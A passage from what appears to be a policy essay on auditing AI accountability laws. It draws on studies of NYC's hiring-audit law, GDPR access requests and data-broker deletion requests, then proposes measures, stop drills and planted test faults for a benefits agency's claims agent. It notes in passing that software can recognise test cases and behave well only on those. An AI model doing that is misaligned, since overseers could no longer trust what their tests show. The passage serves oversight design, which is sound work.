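That autumn, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%), according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024).

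These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some of the others may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided to keep a bad audit to themselves. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

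The results that employers did publish looked good. The audits report an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Some of the tools may well be fair, but employers may also have withheld poor results. In a related study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Although the law sets no minimum ratio, those clients had a reason to withhold a low one, because publishing it could help a rejected candidate sue.

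Gaps in the data can also hide a low ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 published audits and found that many tools could fall below 0.8 once applicants of unknown sex or race were counted. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.8. If another 50 women did not state their sex and the tool selected 15 of them, the true ratio is 0.73. Some new audits also replaced the old ones at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could compare the years.

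The city's enforcement didn't make up for these weaknesses. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department in charge. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

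The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to research why it received so few complaints. If most callers never get through, a low number of complaints is very weak evidence that employers are complying.

A legislature can avoid null compliance in the benefits case by specifying in the law which suspensions require a letter. If every suspension requires one, and the payments database lists every suspension, an auditor can count the missing letters.

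### Requests for data and explanations

Researchers have tested the GDPR's right of access many times, usually by writing to companies as ordinary customers. Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues (2020), in *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat*, investigated 341 organisations and could not obtain the data from 36% of them. Those that handled the request took 16.4 days on average, and 89% met the legal deadline. But almost half of them had flaws that could compromise users' privacy, for example in how they checked who was asking, so a regulator that measured only speed might reward careless organisations.

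Requests for an explanation have also had poor results. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier research, describes a study of 43 news services that recommend articles. After two months, 21% had sent either no reply or only automated ones. In 56% of cases, the researcher had to send a reminder to get an answer from a person. In a Swedish study of seven home insurers with a combined market share of at least 90%, three gave no information about the basic workings of the insurance.

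Some failures are organisational. *Needle in the Haystack* (Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel, 2023) found that some websites still put the data together by hand, which made people wait longer. Other failures are deliberate. *The right of access in automated decision-making* (Custers and Heijne, 2022) surveyed data protection authorities across Europe and found that companies rarely gave useful information about the logic of a decision and often cited trade secrets. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* later limited that excuse, but practice may not have caught up with the law. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) reviewed what major online services had sent in 2023 and found that none had met every requirement.

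A prompt reply can also be false. In *Let My Data Go*, Van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2026) invented a man and used California's privacy law to ask 322 data brokers to delete his data. Data brokers are companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. Only 97 brokers (30%) reported a result, though some of the others may have considered a confirmation page on their website an answer. About eight gave a wrong answer, typically that they had deleted the man's data, even though none could have existed.

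Using an invented man kept brokers from recognising a researcher, but nobody could then check whether a real deletion had taken place. The researchers also couldn't test many brokers because those brokers wanted details that the team couldn't or wouldn't invent, such as a social security number. In the team's earlier *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a researcher asked for access to their own data and could contact more of the brokers, 57% of which responded. A regulator could combine the advantages of both methods by issuing official test identities with real entries in public registers.

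### Measures for the benefits agency

California already makes data brokers publish yearly figures on the requests they receive. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) checked the websites of all 522 registered brokers for five such figures, and had to allow for brokers that merged two of them into one. A law that requires figures should therefore also fix how to calculate them. For the claims agent, they could be these:

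| Duty | Measure | Where the tester gets the figure | How the agency could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Share of decisions that an outsider can reconstruct from the log | A random sample of suspensions | Log every result but not the facts behind it |
| Explain decisions | Share of requests answered in time, with the facts used | Test claimants and real requests | Send everyone a standard letter |
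| Report faults | Share of known faults that the agency reported | Complaints and tribunal rulings | Treat every case as an isolated mistake |
| Halt the agent | Time from first signal to confirmed halt | Call records and the payments database | Start the clock when the manager gives the order |
| Avoid mistaken halts | Share of halts that proved unnecessary | A later review of each halt | Halt only when the fault is obvious |
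| Repair the harm | Share of affected people repaid before their rent was due | Payment records | Count only people who complained |

The tester should draw the sample for the first measure from the payments database, because a suspension that the vendor never logged can't turn up in a sample of the log. A decision counts as reconstructed if someone new to the case can work out from the log which facts the agent used, which version of the model ran and whether a human reviewed the result. If the tester can reconstruct 94 of 100 sampled decisions, the share of all decisions that can be reconstructed is probably between 87% and 98%.

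The starting point matters most when measuring the time to halt. Suppose the first claimant calls about a duplicated wage at 08:20, the manager orders a halt at 10:24, and the database receives its last command at 10:30. The agency could report a six-minute halt even though claimants waited 130 minutes from the first call. An average would also hide the worst cases, so the agency should publish the slowest halt as well as the typical one.

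The acceptable rate of mistaken stops depends on what is being stopped. Claimants' holds cause so little disruption that they are worthwhile even if nine out of ten are mistaken. A halt of the whole agent is far more disruptive and should be mistaken much less often. But a rate of zero over several years would be a bad sign, because it probably means that managers wait until they are certain before halting the agent. The tester should therefore also count the faults that staff had evidence of and didn't act on.

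### How many drills are enough

Suppose the agency runs 30 stop drills and all of them succeed. If the halt fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other drills, the chance of getting through *n* drills without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the halt fails with probability *p* in each drill, the chance that 30 drills all succeed falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. After 30 successes, the agency can therefore be 95% confident only that its halt fails less than about one time in ten. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successes in a row, as with the claims checked before a restart.

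Thirty successes are limited evidence, because a halt that fails one time in 20 would pass all 30 drills about 21% of the time. If one drill fails and the agency changes nothing, it needs 46 drills in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim that the failure rate is below 10%. If it repairs the fault, it should start counting again, because the earlier drills tested a different control.

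At one drill a month, 30 drills take two and a half years and 300 take 25 years. The vendor will have replaced the software long before then. The agency can avoid this problem by testing the parts separately. A program can check 300 times in one night that the database rejects the agent's commands on a copy of the system. But the agency can't test that often whether the night manager answers the phone. If the database block works 99.9% of the time but the manager responds only 90% of the time, the whole halt works about 90% of the time, so the agency should use its few full drills mainly to test people.

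The calculation also assumes that failures don't come in clusters. Newsday reports that state auditors called a hotline 25 times and that five of the calls (20%) failed to connect. The hotline's logs for a 60-day period showed 170 failures in 2,814 calls, or 6%. If every call had a 6% chance of failing, the chance of five or more failures in 25 calls would be less than 2%, so the failures may have been concentrated in particular periods. The small test was still useful, because it revealed a problem that the logs then confirmed and measured. Since failures may cluster, the agency should spread its drills over nights, weekends and the days just after a software update, rather than run all thirty on one quiet afternoon.

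### Running drills without harming claimants

A drill that staff expect shows only that they can follow the plan when they are ready. An unannounced drill should begin with a planted fault and leave staff to notice it. The tester could add 20 invented claimants to the system and give each a duplicated wage report. Only the tester would have the list of their names, and any money paid to them would go back to the agency. The drill would show whether anyone noticed the pattern, whether the letters listed both wage entries, and how long it took to block further suspensions.

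The invented claims must look like real ones, because software can recognise test cases and behave well only on those, as Slack and colleagues showed in an experiment on explanation tools. A vendor could do something similar if every test claimant had the same postcode.

Some drills have to stop the real agent, since a copy may lack the connection that fails. The least harmful drill blocks only suspensions, which delays one or two of them in ten minutes and loses no claimant any money. Halting the whole agent for ten minutes delays about 33 claims, so the agency should do this at a quiet hour, after the day's urgent payments have gone out, with fallback caseworkers on duty. One official who knows about the drill should be able to cancel it at once if a real emergency begins.

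The agency and the vendor can run the routine tests themselves, but a tester appointed by the regulator should choose the dates and faults for the unannounced ones. The vendor's contract should require it to take part and to get the same commitment from the host. Regulators may struggle to do much more. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional inspections don't equip regulators to oversee AI agents, and that governments find it hard to supply the expertise and money needed.

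Claimants' organisations can run some of the easiest tests without anyone's permission. One student researcher needed about 25 hours to send van Kempen and colleagues' 322 deletion requests. A welfare charity could help 50 real claimants ask for explanations in the same week and publish how many got a usable answer before their rent was due. Somebody should also test the regulator soon after the law takes effect. The Comptroller's test calls in New York were made in the law's second year, but would have been just as easy to make in its first month.

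### When the agency improves the figure but not the service

Once a figure affects budgets or careers, the agency has a reason to improve it by any means. If the law counts only suspensions, the vendor could set the agent to cut a payment to €1 instead. If it counts halts, the agency could record an awkward halt as maintenance. The measure should therefore cover any loss of money the agent causes and any period when it isn't running, whatever the agency calls them.

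The tester can also make cheating harder by pairing measures so that gaming one worsens the other. An agency can answer every request on time by sending vague letters, but fewer people will then be able to find a mistake. To measure this, the tester could give 50 volunteers letters about invented claims, half of them containing a duplicated wage, and count how many volunteers spot it. Similarly, an agency can avoid mistaken halts by never halting its agent, but it will then have more people to repay.

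The regulator should publish the definitions in advance and keep the sample, the dates and the planted faults secret. It should keep every year's raw results in one public archive, with names removed, so that poor results stay available after the next report comes out. A few tests should stay the same each year so that results can be compared. The rest should change, because a vendor that knows the only planted fault will be a duplicated wage can train its agent to catch only that.
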